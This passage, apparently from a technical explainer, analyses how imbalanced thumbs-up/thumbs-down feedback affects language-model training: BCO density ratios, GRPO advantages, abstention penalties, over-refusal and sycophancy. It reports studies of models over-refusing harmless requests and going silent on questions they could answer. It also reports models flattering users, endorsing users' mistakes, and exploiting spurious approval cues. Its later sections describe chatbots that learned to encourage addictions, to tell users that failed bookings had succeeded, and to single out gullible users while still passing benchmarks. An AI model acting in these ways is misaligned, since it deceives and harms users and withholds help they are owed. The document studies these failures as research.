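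| Kind of prompt | Approvals | Disapprovals | Density ratio | Disapprovals after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 790 | 10 | 8.8 | 88 |
| Coding | 110 | 90 | 0.14 | 12 |
| All | 900 | 100 | | 100 |

Approvals now outweigh disapprovals by nine to one on both kinds of prompt. BCO averages the loss over each class separately, which removes this factor of nine as well.

Real prompts don't arrive sorted by topic, so the method has to estimate the ratio. Jung and colleagues used a small language model to convert each prompt into a vector of numbers and trained a logistic regression to predict from the vector whether the prompt's answer had received a thumbs-up. Bayes' rule converts the prediction into the density ratio:

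$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid x)}{P(\text{disapproved} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{disapproved})}{P(\text{approved})}$$

The BCO paper assumes that the two classes are equally common, which makes the last fraction 1, so it leaves the fraction out. For the chatbot the fraction is one ninth, and omitting it makes the weights nine times too large, at 79 for writing and 1.2 for coding. Because BCO averages approvals and disapprovals separately, disapproval would then outweigh approval by nine to one on every kind of prompt. In a loss that sums over individual examples, the same mistake would happen to cancel the imbalance, since the disapprovals would count as 790 on writing prompts and 110 on coding prompts, matching the approvals. A developer therefore needs to know both how the software estimates the ratio and how it averages the loss. Training the classifier on equal numbers of approved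 and disapproved prompts avoids the problem.

The weights also make training noisier. Ten disapproved writing answers now account for 88% of the total penalty, and the effective sample size of the 100 disapprovals falls to about 13. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* documents a software version of the method in which the prompt correction is optional and every ratio is kept between 0.5 and 10 by default. These limits prevent extreme weights but make the match less exact. Here, the lower limit would raise the coding weight from 0.14 to 0.5, so the 90 coding disapprovals would count as 45 instead of 12.

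A more basic concern is that the weights make the disapproved prompts resemble the approved ones. This moves most of the penalty to writing, where users were already happy, and most of the complaints about code lose influence. Jung and colleagues also tried the reverse, reweighting approved examples to resemble the disapproved prompts. This did best of all when they trained on labels for Llama-2-7b-chat's responses, but worse than BCO without matching when they used GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Another variant, which also beat both KTO and BCO without matching, gave more weight to prompts whose labels were hard to predict. In the chatbot's log, that would favour coding over writing by about ten to one. Part of the benefit may therefore come from emphasising certain prompts rather than from making the two sets alike.

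### Results for matched prompts

To measure what each correction contributes, Jung and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model on UltraFeedback and compared its answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss, reference point at zero | 12.18% |
| With the midpoint reference point | 13.75% |
| With density ratios | 14.84% |
| With both | 16.16% |

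The full gain of four points depends on a good estimate of the density ratio. The researchers averaged eight logistic regressions trained on different parts of the data. With only one regression, the two corrections together gave a win rate of 14.60%, less than a point above the result for the reference point alone. Adding density ratios improved the results in every test, across two base models and three sets of responses.

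Another experiment varied the share of prompts that had both an approved and a disapproved response. On FLAN prompts with a low share (0.25), KTO and BCO without density ratios both did worse than the supervised fine-tuned model they started from, while BCO with density ratios consistently outperformed it. The theory predicts that the ratios help most when the share is low, because few prompts then appear in both classes. On ShareGPT prompts, though, they helped most when the share was high and there was less mismatch to correct. This is further reason to suspect that the ratios do more than match prompts.

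The later version of the paper defines BCO by its loss and midpoint reference point, without the density ratios. Readers may therefore need to check whether "BCO" in software or in another paper includes them.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

If developers have labels for several answers to each prompt, they don't need to estimate density ratios. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them all, and compares each score with the group's average:

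$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes an answer's probability up or down. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when each answer is either right or wrong, the size of the advantage depends only on how many right and wrong answers the group contains. If $n^+$ answers are approved and $n^-$ are disapproved, each approved answer gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ and each disapproved answer gets $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$. The table gives these values for groups of eight answers.

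| Approved : disapproved | Each approved answer | Each disapproved answer | Total for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 : 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 6 : 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 4 : 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 : 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 8 : 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the two sides always cancel, for rewards of any kind. GRPO thus gives every prompt a weighted ratio of one, whether it is about writing or coding. A judge's leniency also cancels, much as it does in preference pairs, if it raises the scores of all the answers to a prompt equally.

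The drawback is that whichever label is rare within the group gets a large weight. A single disapproval among seven approvals counts seven times as much as each approval. If a judge wrongly rejects one of eight equally good answers, that answer gets the full penalty of 2.65. In a class-weighted log, by contrast, the weight depends on the whole dataset, so one mistaken label barely changes it.

Ordinary chatbot feedback doesn't fit this method directly, since a user usually sees and rates one answer. Developers would have to score the other answers with a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic check. A reward model trained on lopsided ratings can work if the imbalance has only shifted its scores, but not if its training data included too few examples of some kind of failure.

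### Prompts with unanimous labels

If every answer in a group receives the same label, each score equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantages to zero, so the prompt adds nothing to the reward-based part of the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such prompts "zero-variance prompts".

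A lopsided approval share makes them common. If each of $G$ answers independently has a probability $p$ of approval, the chance that all the labels agree is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With the chatbot's approval shares and groups of eight, feedback would be unanimous on about 90% of writing prompts, compared with 1% of coding prompts. Doubling the group size to 16 would lower the writing figure only to 82%. Imbalanced feedback within prompts can therefore leave most of them without a GRPO update, though it doesn't tilt the remaining updates toward approval or disapproval.

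Whether this is a defect depends on what the labels measure. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes it as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on problems that the model solves only some of the time. That makes sense for maths problems with one right answer, because the model has little left to learn from a problem it always solves. Approval is a coarser measure, since eight answers can all earn a thumbs-up and still differ in quality. A fault that all eight share also can't affect the comparison between them.

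The simplest response is to discard unanimous groups and train on the rest. *DSPO* (2025), a method for training search agents, keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure, following an earlier method called DAPO. Every prompt in the update then has some effect, but the developer still has to generate the answers that are discarded. Discarding also changes the mix of topics, and in the chatbot's case would remove most writing prompts. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), simple filtering with 16 answers per prompt was less efficient than the paper's own method, which chooses how many answers to generate, and produced a less accurate model.

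The same researchers also tried a Bayesian prior, which keeps the estimated success rate of a unanimous group from reaching 0% or 100%. For example, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to eight successes gives an estimate of 90%, so each real success is slightly better than expected and earns a small reward. Adding their prior to ordinary GRPO made the updates about 1.5 times as large and improved accuracy.

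*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests adding artificial failures to groups in which every answer was correct. Adding one failure to eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97. Adding more failures increases the advantage further, but the researchers found that larger advantages did not lead to better performance.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) recommends dropping the group average and giving every correct answer +1 and every incorrect one −1. All groups then contribute, including those in which every answer was wrong and a different approach is most needed. But the positive and negative scores no longer cancel within each prompt, so the ratio of approvals to disapprovals affects training again. When the answers are fresh from the current model, the resulting imitation averages out over many samples. If developers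 reuse older answers, a group of eight approvals pushes the model toward all eight, including any habits unrelated to why people approved.

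## Whether feedback dominated by disapproval makes models cautious

A language model can avoid disapproval by giving better answers or by giving fewer of them. If refusals, hedges and silence are never disapproved of, feedback that is mostly disapproving might teach a model to say as little as possible. Developers have produced this effect both on purpose and by accident.

### The argument for caution

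Suppose a coding assistant earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and zero when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $q$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75\,q - 0.25\,(1-q) = q - 0.25$$

A model that maximises reward should therefore show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A classifier with class weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has the same cutoff.

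*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) uses these numbers to explain how Cursor, a code editor, trained its code completion model. The model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The actual reward was more complicated because it also accounted for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter to hide suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning on users' reactions to teach the model itself when to withhold suggestions. To keep the data on-policy, the company released an updated model and collected new reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours.

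The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), so nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected. Other improvements in the new model may have contributed, since Cursor compared only the two finished models.

In this scheme, rejections can outnumber acceptances without making silence the better choice. If users accept 30 of 100 suggestions, the acceptances add 22.5 points and the rejections subtract 17.5, so showing suggestions still scores above zero on average. Silence scores better on average only when the weighted ratio of approvals to disapprovals falls below one. Class weights that balance the chatbot's approvals and disapprovals bring that ratio to exactly one, so the average answer scores no better than silence.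 Correcting for too much approval can therefore make a model more cautious, provided that silence scores zero.

### Scoring rules for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this scoring for much of the confident guessing that persists after training. They propose that each test question should include a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$, so answering would raise the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeded $t$. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

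A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column gives the score per 100 questions if each wrong answer subtracts one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
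| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |
| GPT-5-mini, told always to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −55 |

o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini without instructions if we compare only their accuracy. GPT-5-mini missed few right answers by being cautious, because fewer than one in ten of the extra answers it gave when told to guess were correct.

Stating a penalty in the prompt has a weaker effect than the argument predicts. Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how much credit they would get for abstaining. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each would have scored higher by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure on hard tests, where models kept answering as the penalty rose and their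 average scores turned negative. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer did not help.

For small models, the way the prompt offers abstention can matter far more than the size of the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that an answer was correct.

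### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

In these tests, the penalty was only an instruction. When developers use it as a reward in training, it changes the model itself and has a much larger effect.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on factual questions with GRPO. Right answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. "I don't know" earned −1 in one version of the reward and 0 in the other. The table gives averages over four question-answering tests, run without a search tool.

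| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Both versions penalised wrong answers equally, and both models were wrong more often than right at the start. Penalising abstention as well made it almost vanish, while exempting it from the penalty made it more than triple.

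GRPO's group average explains how the second version adapts to each question. Suppose the model gives six wrong answers to a hard question and abstains twice. The average reward is −0.75, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. On an easier question with four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is +0.25, so abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely. Wei and colleagues observed abstention rising in groups like the first and falling in groups like the second. If abstaining earns −1 instead, it has no advantage over the wrong answers to the hard question, and it still becomes less likely on the easier one.

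How often a model abstains is a poor guide to how well it chooses when to abstain. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama to answer "I don't know" to training questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. This model abstained on 46.6% of questions, about as often as the one trained with the zero reward, but it was right on only 19.9% and wrong on 33.5%. It had learned less well than the zero-reward model when to abstain.

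A model can still answer many questions after training that generously rewards caution. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), expressing uncertainty earned the same reward as a correct answer, so a model would maximise its reward by answering only when it was certain. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Accuracy fell by less than 15% of its previous level. The researchers attribute this to the model being able to earn most of the reward with little change to its behaviour, by keeping the answers it was confident about.

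A model also has to try abstaining before training can reward it. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave a 2-billion-parameter Granite model open-ended maths problems and allowed it to answer "I don't know". It did so 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards, although "I don't know" earned −0.25 and a wrong answer −1. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model abstained 39% of the time, even though "I don't know" now earned −0.5.

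### Silence on questions a model can answer

Ideally, a penalty for wrong answers would make a model decline only the questions it is likely to get wrong. In practice, the model may learn to treat all questions alike, answering or declining depending on its average accuracy.

In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" if the chance of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the reward for "I don't know".

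| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite abstained | Qwen3 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 67.5%. Granite's average answer was therefore worth about −0.06, and the model mostly stopped answering once "I don't know" was worth more. Qwen3's average answer was worth +0.35, more than "I don't know" at every setting. The test had only about 100 questions, so these accuracy rates could be off by up to ten percentage points.

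*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests the role of average success more directly. The researchers trained a model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. Right answers scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and wrong answers scored $-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 2.34$, the total reward for right answers equals the total penalty for wrong ones, so the weighted ratio of approvals to disapprovals is one.

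Below that penalty, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where its chance of being right was so low that abstaining would have earned a higher reward on average. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The weighted ratio predicted both outcomes well.

The prediction failed near the threshold. When the penalty was 1.25 times the break-even level, the weighted ratio was 0.8, but the model still answered 94% of problems. Training also improves accuracy, and at this penalty answering has a positive expected reward once accuracy passes 75%. With a lower penalty, where the model hardly abstained, its accuracy rose from about 71% to 79%. Moderate disapproval can therefore improve a model's answers before it causes the model to abstain.

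Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* why a model that has stopped answering may not start again. If the probability of answering is $\sigma(v)$, its derivative with respect to $v$ is $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. This factor multiplies both the reward gradient and the gradient of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so both become too weak to make the model answer again.

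Their theory holds only if answering loses reward on average and the decision to answer depends partly on parameters shared by all questions. If the model could set its chance of answering separately for each question, it would decline to answer only the hard ones.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering lost reward overall. They tracked 500 questions that the model could reliably answer. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%, although it was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 100%, which shows that disapproval of wrong answers to hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

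A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering for about 6,000 updates, then largely recovered. In both tests, the model had to begin by choosing between a designated "answer" token and a "refuse" token, so the results may not apply to refusals in ordinary prose.

The training algorithm can also change the effect of the penalty the developer chose. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, and a GRPO group contains seven abstentions and one answer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues point out that this lowers the cutoff for answering from 90% to 50%, so the model would learn to give risky answers the penalty was meant to prevent.

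*KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with the rewards that Wei and colleagues used successfully (+1, 0 and −1). Early in training, the model abstained so often that whole groups of responses were abstentions with identical rewards, so learning stopped. Che and colleagues suggest that the successful runs may have used questions on which answering earned a positive reward on average. Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and to withhold low-confidence answers only after deployment.

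A model can be selectively cautious if it can estimate its own chance of being right, as GPT-4o appears to do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would abstain about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or other features did. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, as if the penalty for a wrong answer were about three times the reward for a right one.

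### Refusals and the share of safety examples

Over-caution about harmful requests has a different origin, because refusals usually receive approval in the training data. Anthropic reported in 2022 that an assistant it had trained on human feedback often refused to answer controversial questions, and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The company traced this to its raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the number of disapprovals was not the main cause.

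If refusing is the approved response to harmful requests, a model needs other examples to learn when not to refuse. In the Singlish experiment by Lim and colleagues, adding safe prompts with ordinary answers almost eliminated wrong refusals.

The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to wording that harmful requests share with harmless ones, such as the "kill" in "How do I kill a process on my computer?" The researchers extracted these triggers from harmful training requests and wrote 248 harmless examples containing them. They compared these examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The models trained with Alpaca refused many harmless requests. Those trained with the 248 matched examples refused fewer and struck a better overall balance between wrong refusals and harmful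 answers. Harmful requests made up a much larger share of the training data with the matched examples than with Alpaca, so their share cannot explain the over-refusal.

Other researchers keep safety data at about 10% of the training mix and change its content. *FalseReject* (2025) uses nine general examples for each safety example, and *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses 1,800 general examples and 200 safety ones, with or without a reason in each refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal itself ("I cannot assist with this type of request") from the explanation. Replacing one stock refusal with 15 different phrasings made models more willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. Training on the explanation alone worked even better. Unlike a stock phrase, which is easy to learn and fits any request, an explanation depends on what the user asked.

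These experiments suggest that safety data cause over-refusal when harmless examples are missing or too different from the harmful ones. They don't measure how much over-refusal increases if a developer adds more safety examples of the same kind and changes nothing else.

### When users disapprove of refusals

The argument that disapproval makes models cautious depends on the safe option scoring zero. That holds when a coding assistant makes no suggestion, because the programmer has nothing to reject, but a chatbot's user can give a refusal a thumbs-down. Meta's reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals because users seldom sent a Love Reaction after one. A model may become less cautious as its developer collects more feedback of this kind.

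The one-trait model shows how this can happen. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 of 1,000 requests and answers the other 900, and that users approve of 300 answers and disapprove of 600. The table gives the push on its tendency to refuse when the class weights are equal.

| Users' ratings of the 100 refusals | Push towards refusing |
|---|---|
| None | +30 |
| 50 thumbs-up, 50 thumbs-down | +30 |
| 5 thumbs-up, 95 thumbs-down | −51 |

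Disapprovals outnumber approvals in every row, but the model becomes less cautious in the last one because refusals are rated worse than other responses. The overall ratio determines the direction of the change only when refusals are unrated. In that case, 600 approvals and 300 disapprovals of the other responses would give a push of −30 instead of +30.

Razin and colleagues found that, with DPO, even feedback meant to encourage refusals can reduce them. Penalising wrong answers also does not necessarily make models abstain when no safe option is available. The maths models that learned only from their incorrect solutions generally became more accurate instead.

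The prediction that disapproval makes models cautious therefore fits code completion better than chat. A code completion system can always show nothing, which users can't reject, and with more than 400 million requests a day the model has ample opportunity to learn when to do so. A chatbot can also refuse or say "I don't know", but users may dislike both, and if the model almost never says "I don't know", training has few examples of it to reinforce. To predict whether disapproval will make a chatbot more cautious, a developer would need to compare the ratings of refusals and answers to similar prompts, and check that the data contain enough of each.

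## Whether feedback dominated by approval makes models sycophantic

If 90% of the feedback used to train a chatbot is thumbs-up, the chatbot could become sycophantic because the approvals reinforce whatever it already does, including any flattery. But the cause may instead be that users approve of agreeable answers more often than frank ones, in which case training would favour agreement whatever the overall approval rate.

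If the number of approvals causes sycophancy, it should fade when approvals and disapprovals have equal weight, whereas if users' taste for agreement causes it, it should appear at any ratio. In the one-trait model, a surplus of approvals changes the trained model only when the rated answers differ from its own, which gives some reason to doubt that the number of approvals is the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

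On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

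The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

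Adding a user-feedback reward can make training favor flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, while the user-feedback reward scores it 0.5 higher. If the developer adds the second reward with weight $w$, the flattering answer's total reward exceeds the frank one's by $0.5w - 0.2$. Training discourages flattery when $w$ is below 0.4 and encourages it above that.

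OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user signals. Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they could fail to detect the same flaws that a reward based on those ratings fails to penalise.

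In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the incident, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post gives the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down or the weight of the new reward. The incident suggests that training on user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether a surplus of approvals contributed in this case.

### Whether people approve of agreement

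Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters preferred responses that agreed with the user, using 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the results to fit a logistic regression that predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

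Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear something else. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They used three datasets of human choices, including Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries.

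| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this preference was justified. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable response led by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified approval could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

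The Chatbot Arena figure fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more bias towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. That person is more likely to believe a mistake in the prompt. This is weak evidence because the three datasets differ in many other ways. The conjecture still matters for thumbs-up data, since chatbot users nearly always rate answers to their own prompts.

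Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming their story of being persecuted or scripting romantic messages word for word. It reports that all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and that the pattern held across subjects. However, the ratings applied to whole conversations, and they do not show how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

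The pattern partly reversed when the transcript suggested the harm had already happened. Users who appeared to have acted against their values, or to have adopted value judgements that weren't their own, gave fewer thumbs-up than average, and many expressed regret. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

People may also like some parts of sycophancy and dislike others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire developed over four studies, separates excitement from obsequiousness. Excitement was associated with favourable views of the AI, but obsequiousness was not. Training on approval may therefore produce excitement more readily than obsequiousness.

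### How reward models pass the preference on

A slight preference among raters affects the policy only if the reward model learns it. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions.

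They then sampled several answers to each question from an ordinary fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-$N$). Increasing $N$ made the selected answers more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

The reward model behind Claude 2 showed a similar mixture of preferences when Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

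Training against this reward model made Claude 2 more sycophantic in some ways but not all. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. Best-of-$N$ sampling made an earlier model less likely to repeat such mistakes or to change its answers to fit users' stated beliefs.

A newer Anthropic reward model was close to neutral on disempowering answers. *Who's in Charge?* tested it with 360 prompts written to invite such answers, such as requests for a verdict on a personal decision, and sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the highest-reward response neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor raised it much. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, which may have offset the tilt in users' ratings.

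### Training on Love Reactions

Meta's experiment with Love Reactions is a useful test of the two explanations because approvals made up only 10% of the reward model's training data. If ingratiating behaviour came only from a surplus of approvals, this reward model should not have encouraged it.

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love Reactions. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3. The researchers then tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

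| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love Reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the models trained on Love Reactions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model trained with the highest weight on Love Reactions sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a Love Reaction, so the model had learned a feature that correlated with approval but didn't cause it.

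Approvals were a small minority of the feedback in this study, but training still amplified the response features associated with them. The study is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, since the researchers measured tone and farewells, not agreement with false claims. But they found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, which would leave little to counteract a preference for pleasing falsehoods.

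### Manipulation learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports more serious behaviour in chatbots trained on ratings from simulated users. In most of the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct served as both the chatbot and the users. Some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as gambling. Others wanted political agreement, advice on a risky choice, or help with a booking that always failed because of a software error they couldn't see.

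In each round, the researchers scored a batch of conversations and labelled the top sixteenth approved and the bottom sixteenth disapproved, so the two labels were about equally common. They trained the chatbot on these conversations using KTO with a target ratio of 1.05, then collected new conversations from the updated model.

The chatbot started as a safety-trained model that seldom behaved harmfully, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging addictions and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful. Approvals did not outnumber disapprovals, so a surplus of approvals can't explain these results. The simulated users' approval of harmful answers was enough to make the models more harmful.

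Williams and colleagues first tried a method that trains only on the highest-rated conversations. It led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. This is the closest their work comes to comparing ratios, since one method used approvals alone and the other used an even balance of approvals and disapprovals. But the two methods also differ in other ways.

In a more realistic version, only some of the users seeking encouragement rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, but it could also learn from less direct clues. When half of the users were susceptible and differed from the others only in preferring red to blue, the chatbot learned to identify them by their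 favourite colour. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, it learned to tell them apart during the conversation but made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

If 98% of users dislike harmful encouragement, the average correlation between encouragement and approval is negative, but a model that can recognise the other 2% still gets more approval by encouraging them. A developer who checked only the average could miss this. Standard tests may not detect it either. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

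These results all depended on simulated ratings, and some scenarios were artificial. For instance, users who took a harmful action always had a good experience afterwards. The experiments show what models can learn from such approval, but they don't measure how common it is.

### How much sycophancy comes from earlier training

Preference tuning may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the rates before and after preference tuning.

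| Model | Abandoning correct answers | Echoing opinions | Protecting self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
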